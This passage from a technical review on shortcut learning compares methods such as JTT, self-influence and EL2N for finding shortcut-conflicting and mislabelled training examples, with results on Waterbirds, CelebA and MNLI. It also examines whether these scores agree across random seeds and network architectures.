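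The sharp gull has the same $p$ as the ordinary gull over the ocean, although the sharp gull's background contributes nothing. The rare waterbird has the same $p$ as the gull in the forest, although no shortcut misleads the network. The mislabelled sparrow has the lowest $p$ of all, so a method for finding conflicting examples would pick it first.

The gull that resembles a landbird gets a middling score, even though the network relies completely on the water to classify it and would otherwise call it a landbird.

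A removal test would measure the background column directly, so it would separate the sharp gull from the ordinary one and the rare waterbird from the gull in the forest. It would not identify the mislabelled sparrow, because the forest really is evidence against the sparrow's assigned label.

The confusion remains even when the signal is read at the end of training. Kumar's blurring test flagged 462 Waterbirds images, and 293 of them were shortcut-aligned. The test flagged 7.3% of landbirds on land and 70.7% of landbirds on water, but the landbirds-on-land group is 19 times as large and accounted for more than half of all flagged images. Blurring may change the prediction for a small or distant bird regardless of the background.

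Kumar considers these false alarms harmless because giving an aligned image extra weight does little damage. That is plausible on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose, but the evidence is a single run on one dataset. If many of the flagged images had wrong labels, the extra weight would do more damage.

### How label noise swamps the conflicting examples

Conflicting examples are rare, so mislabelled examples can outnumber them even when label noise is moderate. Suppose someone flips 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random. About 455 aligned images now have a wrong label, while 216 of the 240 conflicting images keep the right one. A score that detected every disagreement between background and given label would flag these 671 images, about two thirds of them mislabelled.

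Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found that LfF and JTT gave similar scores to mislabelled aligned examples and correctly labelled conflicting ones. As they corrupted more labels, the performance of LfF on Colored MNIST and JTT on Waterbirds fell below that of standard training. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports that LfF's training on a noisy Colored MNIST collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover.

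Cleaning the labels first has the opposite drawback. Ahn and Yun tried several methods for detecting wrong labels on a dataset with almost 5,000 mislabelled examples. Nearly all the methods removed most of the wrong labels but also discarded valuable conflicting examples, because these were difficult too.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on worst-group accuracy in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They compared their own method, POTER, with AFR, which gives high-loss examples more weight while retraining only the last layer, and KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds for different shares of flipped labels.

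| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

AFR's decline is consistent with mistaken detection, but Group DRO also declines, and it uses group labels rather than detecting the conflicting images. Wrong labels therefore also do harm after detection. If the groups are formed from the noisy labels, then at 10% noise about 350 of the 400 images in the "waterbird on land" group actually show landbirds, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

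### Telling a wrong label from a misleading shortcut

In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) explain that a standard detector of wrong labels works poorly on conflicting examples because they differ from mislabelled ones. A gull in the desert has a misleading background but still looks like a gull, while a sparrow labelled "waterbird" lacks the features that waterbirds share.

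The detector, self-influence, estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if training had left it out:

$$I(z) = \nabla\ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

Here $\nabla\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A mislabelled picture has high self-influence because the network can't learn its wrong label from any other picture. By the end of training, the network has learned what gulls look like from other pictures, so leaving out the gull in the desert changes little. At that point, self-influence found conflicting examples with a precision mostly below 25% on the four datasets that Jung and colleagues tested.

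Precision was better early in training, when the network relied mainly on the shortcut. Jung and colleagues therefore compute self-influence at epoch 5, in a network trained with the generalised cross-entropy that LfF also uses. Their argument implies that a value that is high early and low later would indicate a misleading shortcut, while one that stays high would indicate a wrong label. This would fail if the network memorised the conflicting examples instead of learning the core feature, because their self-influence would also stay high.

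*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) also uses changes over time. Entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, stayed high for mislabelled images. But it could not separate a harmless mole labelled as melanoma from a correctly labelled mole that was hard to recognise. Agreement between prediction and label was more informative. Predictions for mislabelled images persistently disagreed with the given label, while those for hard but correctly labelled images sometimes agreed and sometimes did not. A conflicting example that the network misclassifies for most of training would still look mislabelled by this measure.

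Ahn and Yun use entropy for a different purpose, as a shortcut score that ignores the given label. They train a network mainly on examples that appear to be aligned and correctly labelled, then draw examples for the final training in proportion to their entropy. In the table of six images, the gull in the forest has an entropy of 0.67, while the mislabelled sparrow has 0.50, the same as the ordinary gull over the ocean, so the wrong label no longer raises the score. But the gull that resembles a landbird has an entropy of 0.66, so a core feature that is hard to recognise still looks like a misleading shortcut. Entropy also misses conflicting examples on which the network is confidently wrong, because confident predictions have low entropy.

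On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting examples and 10% label noise, Ahn and Yun's full method raised accuracy on an unbiased test set from 39.24% to 91.81%. The gain on the BAR action photographs was smaller, from 54.37% to 62.30%. The final stage also uses a method designed to resist label noise, so the entropy score accounts for only part of these gains.

Two recent methods instead use a small, trusted set of examples with group labels. Jo and colleagues build a reference set from correctly labelled conflicting images. Within each labelled class, they compute the optimal transport, which moves the total weight of the training images onto the reference images while minimizing the sum of each amount moved times the squared distance between the two images' features. Each training image gets a value $f_i$, which measures how much this minimum sum would rise if the image had more weight, and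 its training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.

If a photo of a sparrow in a forest is mislabelled "waterbird", its features should be far from those of the reference pictures of waterbirds on land, and it should get a low weight. This assumes that the features describe the bird and not only the forest. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that two networks represent as highly similar, mainly because of their backgrounds, although the birds are very different. Jo and colleagues' results suggest that their features contained enough information about the bird.

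The weights also vary within groups. A waterbird on a background of mixed land and water got more weight than one on open water, which is the kind of difference a per-example score should capture.

A harder test put all the label noise in the conflicting groups. As the share of wrong labels there rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%. When most labels in a group are wrong, a mislabelled example's nearest neighbours are likely to have the same wrong label. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), which presents the neighbour-based correction, also assumes that the underlying network was trained on clean data.

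*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar separation using influence estimates. Almost all mislabelled minority examples got weights near zero, while most correctly labelled minority examples got more weight than majority-group examples. This method and POTER can separate label noise from shortcut conflict, but only when someone already knows the shortcut well enough to label a reference set.

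### A test on ten datasets

Even without added label noise, the scores vary widely in how well they find conflicting examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five scores. Three are based on training: EL2N, the forgetting count, and uncertainty, which is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The other two use only distances between images or texts in a pretrained network's feature space. SelfSup is the distance to the nearest cluster centre, and SupProto is the distance to the centre of the example's class.

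They measured detection with average precision. They sorted the examples from highest to lowest score, calculated the share of examples so far that were conflicting each time they reached another conflicting one, and averaged these shares. If the only two conflicting examples rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. For a random order, the expected value is about the percentage of conflicting examples in the dataset.

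EL2N and uncertainty were well above chance on all five datasets in the main comparison, while the forgetting count was less reliable. The datasets were Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, MetaShift, UrbanCars-C and CivilComments. In UrbanCars-C, the only shortcut is the object beside the car. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The table shows average precision (%), with a dash where Dharmasiri and colleagues give no number.

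| Score | Waterbirds | UrbanCars-C | MetaShift | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.7 | 5.0 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| Forgetting count | 23.9 | 13.8 | 35.9 | – |
| SupProto | – | 5.2 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| SupProto, fine-tuned network | – | 6.8 | 34.5 | 45.8 |

On Waterbirds, the forgetting count reaches five times chance. On MetaShift, it barely beats SupProto, which involves no training on the dataset. Dharmasiri and colleagues describe the distance-based scores as near chance on the more realistic datasets. That fits most of these numbers, although 45.8% on CivilComments is a modest improvement. On CelebA, MNLI and a version of UrbanCars with two shortcuts, the distance-based scores do about as well as the training-based ones.

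These experiments don't test scores from the very start of training. For images, Dharmasiri and colleagues computed EL2N after 20 epochs and counted forgetting events over 200 epochs. With their settings on Waterbirds, the number of steps times the learning rate is about 3 after 20 epochs, more than 60 times the value for JTT's first network. Scores computed earlier might have identified more of the conflicting examples.

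### Why balanced subsets could still fail

Dharmasiri and colleagues also trained new models on the examples with the highest EL2N scores. The shortcut was indeed weaker in these subsets. On UrbanCars-C, the object beside the car matches the label in 95% of all images. If both kinds of object are equally common, their measurements imply that the object matches the label in about 77% of the highest-scoring tenth of the images and in nearly all of the lowest-scoring tenth.

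Contrary to expectation, a weaker shortcut often did not make the new model more robust. The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) for random subsets, the hardest examples by EL2N score, and random subsets balanced using the true group labels.

| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Balanced 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 68.5 | 88.6 |
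| UrbanCars-C | 52.0 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 60.0 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 81.7 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| MNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 58.4 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 76.1 |

Models trained on the hardest tenth of CivilComments had an average accuracy of 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. On MNLI, the average was 19.5%, compared with about 33% from guessing. These models had learned something close to the opposite of the task, as would happen if many of the hardest examples were mislabelled or so unusual that their features normally indicate another class.

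Easy examples are not always the harmful ones. On CelebA, training on the easiest 40% of examples by EL2N score gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.0%. This was more than twice the accuracy from training on the hardest 40%, and higher than the 71.1% from a balanced subset of the same size.

To separate difficulty from group balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C with the same number of examples from each group, choosing either the hardest, the easiest or random examples within each group. The hardest examples gave comparable or worse robustness, although the shortcut was equally weak in all three subsets. Balancing the backgrounds stops them from predicting the label, but the network still needs recognisable birds to learn the core feature from.

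They also tried dropping the top-scoring 3% of examples before choosing the hardest ones. This strengthened the shortcut slightly, but it improved worst-group accuracy on several small subsets where keeping them had failed badly. The result fits the view that the examples with the very highest scores are often noisy or extremely rare.

### When the shortcut is rare

Conflicting examples are rare and difficult on the standard benchmarks, but Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, study cases in which most examples have no shortcut. They train a network to classify faces from CelebA as male or female. About 10% of the male faces in the training set wear glasses and none of the female faces do, so glasses are a shortcut for "male".

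Adding a few men with glasses to the training set considerably lowered accuracy on women with glasses. But how easily the network learned a face did not indicate whether the person wore glasses. Mulchandani and Kim report the same problem when half of the men wear glasses, a figure given in the training details in their appendix.

The condition for early learning explains why. Suppose there are 1,000 faces, half of them male, and 50 of the men wear glasses. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the factor for glasses is $50/1000 = 0.05$, and the factor for the male core feature is $500/1000 = 0.5$. Glasses lead early in training only if

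$$0.05\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2 > 0.5\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2,$$

which means that their squared magnitude must be more than ten times that of the core feature. In the Waterbirds example, a ratio of 1.11 was enough. If half of the men wear glasses, the required ratio is 2.

Clustering the outputs, as SPARE does, also becomes harder. The outputs for men with and without glasses differ by $0.05\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2$, compared with $0.9\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ for waterbirds on water and on land. If the two shortcuts are equally strong, the gap for glasses is one-eighteenth as large, and ordinary differences between faces can easily hide it.

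Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern after adding a coloured line to some images of one class in CIFAR-10. Nearly all the images with the line were in the easier half of the training set when the shortcut was strong, but they were spread evenly from easy to hard when it was weaker. The network still relied on the weaker shortcut. It assigned 13.76% of test images from another class to the line's class when the line was added, compared with 58.0% for the strong shortcut. Early difficulty can therefore contain almost no information about a shortcut that affects the final model.

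### Which examples teach the shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim then asked whether all examples with a shortcut contribute equally to learning it. They first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and measured each image's difficulty at epoch 10 with the same formula as EL2N. They took this as the difficulty of the core feature because the images did not yet contain the shortcut, a line. They then added the line to either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set).

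After training a new network, they added the line to every test image of a second class. The network assigned almost none of these test images to the first class when the line had been in the 100 easiest training images, but almost all of them when it had been in the 100 hardest. When they repeated the experiment with groups of 100 between the two extremes, reliance on the line rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

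The errors that remain during training may explain this. Gradient descent strengthens a feature according to the total remaining error on the examples that contain it. At the start, the errors are about equal, so the network begins to learn the line in both cases. Suppose the error is later 0.01 on each easy image and 0.6 on each hard one. The total error strengthening the line feature is then 1 for the 100 easy images and 60 for the 100 hard ones.

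The network's behaviour over time fits this account. When the line was in the easiest images, the network learned the shortcut in the first few epochs but stopped relying on it in the second half of training. When the line was in the hardest images, its reliance stayed the same or increased. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its value at epoch 80, halfway through training, which may have affected when the change occurred.

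An early checkpoint would therefore overstate the shortcut's lasting effect in the easiest images, because the network was using the line at that point but later stopped.

The result was less extreme on MNLI. Mulchandani and Kim removed every pair with a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradiction pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 67.42% without the shortcut, 55.22% with "never" in the easiest pairs, and 1.04% with it in the hardest. Easy examples contributed much less to the shortcut than hard ones, but the 12-point loss seems inconsistent with the claim that easy examples don't contribute to it.

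The hardest images or sentence pairs may also include mislabelled ones. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog", an added line is the only feature that supports the label, so training strongly favours learning it. Mulchandani and Kim do not separate wrong labels from core features that are hard to learn, so label noise may account for some of the effect.

### Removing the hardest examples

In the CelebA task, removing the hardest 10% of the male faces with glasses considerably improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not improve it. This is direct evidence about influence because the researchers retrained the model after removing the examples.

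When the shortcut is too weak to detect, examples that contain it are spread evenly over all levels of difficulty. The paper's pruning method therefore removes the same proportion of the hardest examples from each class, without identifying which ones contain the shortcut. This worked for the glasses and for Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in which classes such as skis and dog sleds share snowy surroundings.

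When the shortcut is strong, the hardest examples are mostly those that conflict with it, and removing them would make the model rely on the shortcut more. In that case, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to prune only within the groups that align with the shortcut. The table shows accuracy (%) on the two benchmarks where they did this. The JTT and Group DRO results come from other work.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average |
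|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.81 | 98.10 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.0 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| Pruning with group labels | 90.93 | 92.48 | 75.88 | 81.07 |

The Waterbirds result provides little evidence on whether removing the *hardest* images matters, because Mulchandani and Kim also make the two classes equal in size. This requires removing at least 2,569 images of landbirds on land, which alone makes the background a much weaker predictor. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiment on Waterbirds, choosing the aligned images at random worked as well as choosing them by the difficulty of the bird.

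JTT copies difficult examples because many of them conflict with the shortcut, whereas Mulchandani and Kim remove difficult examples that contain it. Both methods improve worst-group accuracy, so difficulty alone does not determine whether an example should be copied or removed.

In *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in both easy and hard posts in a dataset for detecting sexism. When the labels were imbalanced, easy sexist posts and hard non-sexist posts were especially likely to contain them. A word associated with sexism could produce this pattern by making sexist posts that contain it easy to classify and harmless posts that contain it hard. Pruning both kinds of post improved performance.

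These results weaken the case for any method that treats the easiest examples as the main problem. Du and colleagues' method, for example, lowers the model's confidence on examples with a high shortcut degree. Some of these examples have core features so easy that the shortcut hardly matters in the end. The network may learn far more about the shortcut from examples that pair it with a hard core feature, but their explanations or predictions are more likely to change during training, which lowers their shortcut degree. The shortcut degree can still help find examples that contain a strong shortcut, but it does not measure which examples cause the network to rely on it.

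### Checking what a score measures

Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately, as Fazla and Hashemi do, addresses the problem of the middling score. An ocean photo of a gull that resembles a landbird should have a low shortcut loss and a high core loss. But a mislabelled image can have high losses on both. Their selection method begins by choosing at random from the images with high shortcut losses, so mislabelled images would enter the selected data before the core score is used.

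Du and colleagues compared the correct scores with shuffled ones, which shows whether the scores contain useful information about individual examples, but not what kind of information. A pure measure of difficulty could also beat its shuffled version if easy examples benefited from different treatment. Shuffling scores only among examples with similar losses would be a stricter control, because any remaining advantage would have to come from something other than difficulty.

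The most direct check is a removal test on a sample. For Waterbirds, one could take 100 images spread across the range of scores, swap their backgrounds, and correlate the change in the labelled class's logit with the score. If the two were unrelated, the correlation would usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.2, so a sample of this size could reveal a moderate relationship. One would also need to check the images' labels, since swapping the background does not reveal a wrong label. The test covers only known shortcuts that can be edited, but it can show whether a score tracks reliance on them before anyone uses the score on the whole dataset.

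## Whether scores agree across architectures and training runs

A removal test on one network shows what a score measures in that network, but a different network, or a second run of the same one, might score the examples differently. Researchers studying the general difficulty of examples have found that networks agree well when scores are averaged over many runs, but a single run ranks individual examples unreliably. The evidence on whether shortcut scores agree is mostly indirect.

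### What could stay the same

Stability can mean that two networks rank the examples in the same order, that they flag the same examples, or that scores from one network are useful for training another. Rank correlation measures agreement in order. Overlap measures agreement between flagged sets, and is the number of examples flagged by both networks divided by the number flagged by at least one.

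Two networks can flag the same shortcut-conflicting images even when their full sets of flagged images overlap little. JTT flagged 258 Waterbirds images, of which 118 were shortcut-conflicting. If a second network flagged the same 118 conflicting images and 140 different aligned ones, the overlap would be only $118/398 \approx 0.30$. This low overlap might hardly affect the final model, since replacing JTT's flagged images with random ones from the same groups barely changed worst-group accuracy. But someone who audits a dataset by inspecting the 50 highest-scoring images would see mostly different images if the order changed.

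### What is known about shortcut scores directly

Published correlations between the shortcut scores that two architectures give the same examples are hard to find and may not exist. Du and colleagues trained BERT and DistilBERT three times each, with different random seeds. They report the models' accuracies but not how well the shortcut scores agreed. LTGR raised DistilBERT's accuracy by 2.05 points on HANS and 0.68 on MNLI-hard, less than it raised BERT's. Each student learned from a teacher of its own architecture, so these gains don't show whether BERT's scores would have helped DistilBERT.

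Agreement between these two models would also be a weak test. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and half of the shortcut degree depends on a list of frequent words that is the same for both. It would be more informative to correlate the two models' scores on the other half, the similarity between early and late explanations.

Jung and colleagues provide some evidence about agreement across seeds. They computed self-influence at epoch 5 in three networks with different initial weights, took the 100 highest-scoring examples of each class in each network, and kept only those on all three lists. This improved the precision of detecting conflicting examples by 16.11% on average, so correct detections recur across runs more often than false alarms do. For instance, if each list had 60 conflicting examples and 40 aligned ones, and all three lists shared 50 conflicting examples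 but only 10 aligned ones, precision would rise from 60% to 83%. The improvement also means that some of the examples a single run flags are specific to that run.

The usefulness of a selection can also vary between seeds. In a preliminary experiment, *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) used three seeds of the language model RoBERTa to divide SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, into typical and minority examples. Training on the typical examples instead of a random selection lowered performance for all three divisions, by an average of 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 5.9.

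The best evidence that scores are useful across architectures is that the tenth of Waterbirds Fazla and Hashemi selected also helped three other network designs. Much of that benefit probably came from balancing the groups, which doesn't require architectures to agree much about individual images.

Networks with different architectures might also disagree at the same epoch simply because one has progressed further. Yang and colleagues clustered outputs after one or two epochs for pretrained networks, but after eight epochs for a network trained from random weights on Restricted ImageNet.

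### Do networks rely on the same shortcuts?

If different networks relied on different shortcuts, their scores would be unlikely to agree. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared 89 ImageNet models in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They used the internal units of one ResNet-50 to detect features such as water behind an otter, and had people decide which were shortcuts. For each of 357 classes, they measured the difference in each model's accuracy between the ten validation images with the strongest shortcut features and the ten with the weakest.

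The differences correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models, and varied 3.1 times as much across classes as across models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matter far more than the training method. But the comparison used the same 20 images per class for every model. If the ten images with the weakest shortcut happened to be blurred or badly framed, all the models would do worse on them, which would raise the correlation even if the models shared no shortcut. The result also covers only class averages in fully trained models, so it doesn't show whether scores from two networks would put the otters in the same order early in training.

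Smaller comparisons have found clearer differences. For example, BERT and RoBERTa relied on different numbers of word patterns in MNLI. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021, *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*) trained a linear classifier and a 56-layer ResNet ten times each on a Colored MNIST dataset. The table shows average accuracy (%), with standard deviations in brackets.

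| Network | Trained on plain digits, tested on plain | Trained on coloured digits, tested on coloured | Trained on coloured digits, tested on plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 90.8 (1.2) | 97.0 (0.7) | 61.7 (8.2) |
| ResNet-56 | 99.6 (0.1) | 99.9 (0.1) | 38.4 (12.8) |

The larger network lost far more accuracy without the colours. Its ten runs had nearly identical accuracy on coloured digits but varied widely on plain ones, so even runs of the same network can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut.

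### Difficulty across training runs

Much more is known about whether networks agree on which examples are difficult. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same architecture with different initial weights and batch orders. After each epoch $e$, they calculated the share of the $N$ networks that classified an example correctly:

$$\text{TPa}^e(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_i^e(x)=y\}.$$

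Twenty-seven ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet learned the images in a similar order. When each network classifies half of the images correctly, a typical image would be classified correctly by 13 or 14 networks if they learned independently, while all 27 would classify the same half correctly if they learned in the same order. The results were much closer to the second pattern, often after only a few epochs. Networks trained on separate parts of a dataset also learned a shared test set in almost the same order.

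Hacohen and colleagues built image datasets that networks learned successfully, but the order in which they learned the examples varied from run to run. The order also varied when the researchers shuffled the labels of ordinary data. Agreement therefore depends on the dataset as well as on how networks learn.

Scores that broadly agree across runs can still rank individual images very differently. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and computed several difficulty scores, including the forgetting count and EL2N at epoch 20. They averaged each score over five runs and compared it with the average over another five. The median image's rank differed by 3–10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, depending on the score. When they split the dataset in half by score, 5–20% of the images fell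 in different halves under the two averages.

Shortcut scores often come from a single run, and these are probably less stable than an average over five runs. Scores also varied more between runs for difficult examples than for easy ones. Shortcut-conflicting examples are usually difficult, so their scores may be among the noisiest. However, the scores of difficult examples are also more spread out, which makes the examples easier to tell apart.

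Some of this variation arises because an image is harder for one run's network than for another's. Kwok and colleagues found that closely related scores, such as EL2N and the length of the gradient, agreed better within one run than their averages over runs would predict. If an image had an unusually high EL2N score in one run, its gradient tended to be unusually long in the same run.

The lowest correlation between seeds comes from fully trained networks. *UNSEEN* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked CIFAR-100 images by the entropy of a network's predictions, and two runs that differed only in their seed produced rankings that correlated at 0.43. By the end of training, entropy was close to zero for 78% of the images, so tiny differences determined much of the order. Scores from early in training should be less tightly clustered, so the 0.43 probably doesn't apply to them directly.

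Xu and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.92 by scoring images only with networks that had not trained on them. They divided the data into four parts and trained a network on each, so every image's score was an average from three networks. A standard formula shows how much of the improvement averaging can explain. If the correlation between two single runs is $r$, then the correlation between two averages over $k$ separate runs is

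$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.43$ and $k = 3$, this gives 0.69. Most of the remaining improvement presumably comes from scoring unseen images, as Utama and colleagues do with their small-sample model. Averaging alone would take about 12 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9.

### Difficulty across architectures

Hacohen and colleagues report that different architectures also learn examples in a highly correlated order. A stronger network first learns the examples that a weaker one learns, then learns others. This fits the pattern on shortcut benchmarks, where most networks learn the aligned examples first. AdaBoost, which combines many simple linear classifiers, learned the examples in a different order, so the agreement between neural networks is not just due to typical examples being easier for any method.

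Kwok and colleagues trained 20 networks of each architecture, using ResNets and VGGs of different widths and depths, and tested whether each image's average score differed between architectures. Many of the differences were larger than chance could explain, especially between ResNet and VGG. For most scores, the values for eight images were enough to tell every VGG-16 from every ResNet-20 in a new set of runs. Using the eight images whose scores were least sensitive to architecture worked no better than guessing.

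These eight images were the most sensitive of 50,000, and with 20 runs per type, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The result shows that architecture has a consistent effect on some images, but not that rankings from the two architectures differ greatly overall. The most sensitive images were also visibly harder, so the differences may be concentrated among the examples that many shortcut scores are designed to find.

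### Choosing a weak network as the scorer

Some methods use a scorer that differs from the network being improved. Dagaev and colleagues reason that a very small network can learn simple shortcuts but little else. They train one and weight each example by $1-p$, where $p$ is the small network's probability for the true label. They then use these weights to train a large network.

They tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 30% of the images, they added either a short coloured line or a faint noise pattern that indicated the class. The small network had one convolutional layer with four channels, and the large ones were ResNet-56 and VGG-11. They then fitted a simple classifier to the weights to see whether the weights identified the altered images. With weights from the small network, the classifier was 91.5% accurate for the line and 90.4% for the noise. With weights from ResNet-56,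 it was about 70.0% accurate for both, the same as calling every image unaltered.

The weights that the small network assigned to training examples worked for both large architectures, even though these were very different from it. Their accuracy was similarly high whether the added cue was helpful, absent or misleading. Weights from a large network helped less with misleading cues and lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Two large networks could still have agreed closely with each other, since the weights from both contained almost no information about the shortcut.

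The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the large networks trained for up to 150 epochs and could fit nearly every image with or without the cue. A ResNet-56 stopped after one epoch might have produced much better weights. The small network also has to be too weak for the task. The benefit was smaller on easy class pairs, perhaps because the small network could partly learn to recognise the objects. A scorer that works for one dataset may therefore be too capable for another.

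### Predicting when a whole run will fail

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tested whether a warning sign learned from one architecture works on another. The warning applies to a whole training run, not individual examples. Small convolutional networks learned to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images with a coloured corner pixel that always matched the label. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together at first, then separated. A logistic regression model used signals from the previous 100 training steps to predict whether a lasting gap would begin within the next 200.

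Monin then applied the same predictor, without retraining it, to a fully connected network. The table gives its accuracy on balanced data, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Signals used | Convolutional networks | Fully connected networks |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Confidence and entropy of the outputs | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sizes of weights and gradients | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Training time only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

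The signals from outputs carried over, while those from weights and gradients became misleading. This suggests that output-based shortcut scores may transfer better than gradient-based ones, although predicting when a gap will appear is a different task from ranking examples. The networks were also tiny, the shortcut was perfect, and the transfer test used only 49 runs.

In convolutional runs where no lasting gap appeared, a predictor that used only the current values gave a false warning at 75–82% of the steps tested. Adding the average, spread and trend over the last 100 steps reduced the rate to about 3%. A score from a single checkpoint could have a similar weakness, which would be another reason for scores to disagree between runs.

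### A decisive test

A direct test would compute the same shortcut score in several unrelated architectures, such as a ResNet, a VGG and a vision transformer, with perhaps ten seeds each. Waterbirds would be a suitable dataset because its groups are known and its backgrounds can be swapped. At least one network should start from weights pretrained on different data, because shared pretraining data alone might make the scores agree. To deal with the timing problem, one could record each score when the network reaches a set accuracy on the aligned images. All runs should use the same batch size, since it affects how long a shortcut dominates.

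The correlation between architectures then has to be compared with the correlation between seeds, known as the score's reliability. If scores vary from run to run, two architectures can't correlate perfectly even if they have the same preferences on average. Dividing by the reliabilities corrects for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}.$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between single runs of architectures $A$ and $B$, while $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the correlations between two runs of the same architecture. Suppose the correlation between architectures is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The corrected value is

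$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.6\times0.7}}\approx 0.69.$$

A corrected value near 1 would mean that changing the architecture matters no more than changing the seed. At 0.69, the architectures' average rankings would also differ, sharing only about half of their variance ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$). The uncorrected 0.45 is still the relevant figure for reusing scores from a single run. Averaging five runs of each architecture would raise this correlation to about 0.63. The formula assumes that the random differences between runs are independent, and it is only approximate for ranks.

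An overall correlation can also be misleading because it combines agreement on which examples are conflicting or aligned with agreement on the order within each group. Suppose both networks score every conflicting example above every aligned one, but order the examples within each group at random. If a fraction $q$ of the examples is conflicting, the rank correlation is still $3q(1-q)$, even though the networks agree only on which group each example belongs to. The table also gives the correlation of the raw scores if the group averages are four standard deviations apart.

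| Share of conflicting examples | Rank correlation | Correlation of raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in Waterbirds | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 30%, as in MetaShift | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On MetaShift, a rank correlation of 0.6 could therefore come entirely from separating the groups. On Waterbirds, even if both networks separated the groups perfectly, an overall rank correlation of 0.45 would require a correlation of about 0.36 among the aligned images. Separating the groups is enough for finding conflicting examples, but a claim that the score measures how strongly each example relies on the shortcut requires agreement within the aligned group.

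Class differences can also make networks appear to agree more than they do. Waterbirds on water make up 23% of the aligned images, and JTT flagged them far more often than landbirds on land. If two networks both gave every waterbird on water a higher difficulty score than every landbird on land, the rank correlation among aligned images would be about 0.53 even if their rankings within each class were unrelated. The correlation should therefore be computed separately for each class within the aligned group.

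The reliabilities have to come from the same subset as the correlation, because scores that vary less are usually less reliable. If the correlation between architectures is 0.2 within a subset and the reliabilities there are 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.58. Using the overall reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 would give 0.31 and understate the agreement.

Even within a group, two networks may agree because the same core features are difficult for both. Kwok and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among their difficulty scores. Jung and colleagues give an example from a face dataset in which age is the label and gender is the shortcut. Among the high-scoring conflicting images, boys and very elderly women ranked above young men who looked older and elderly women who looked younger. Two networks could agree on this order because both recognise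 age.

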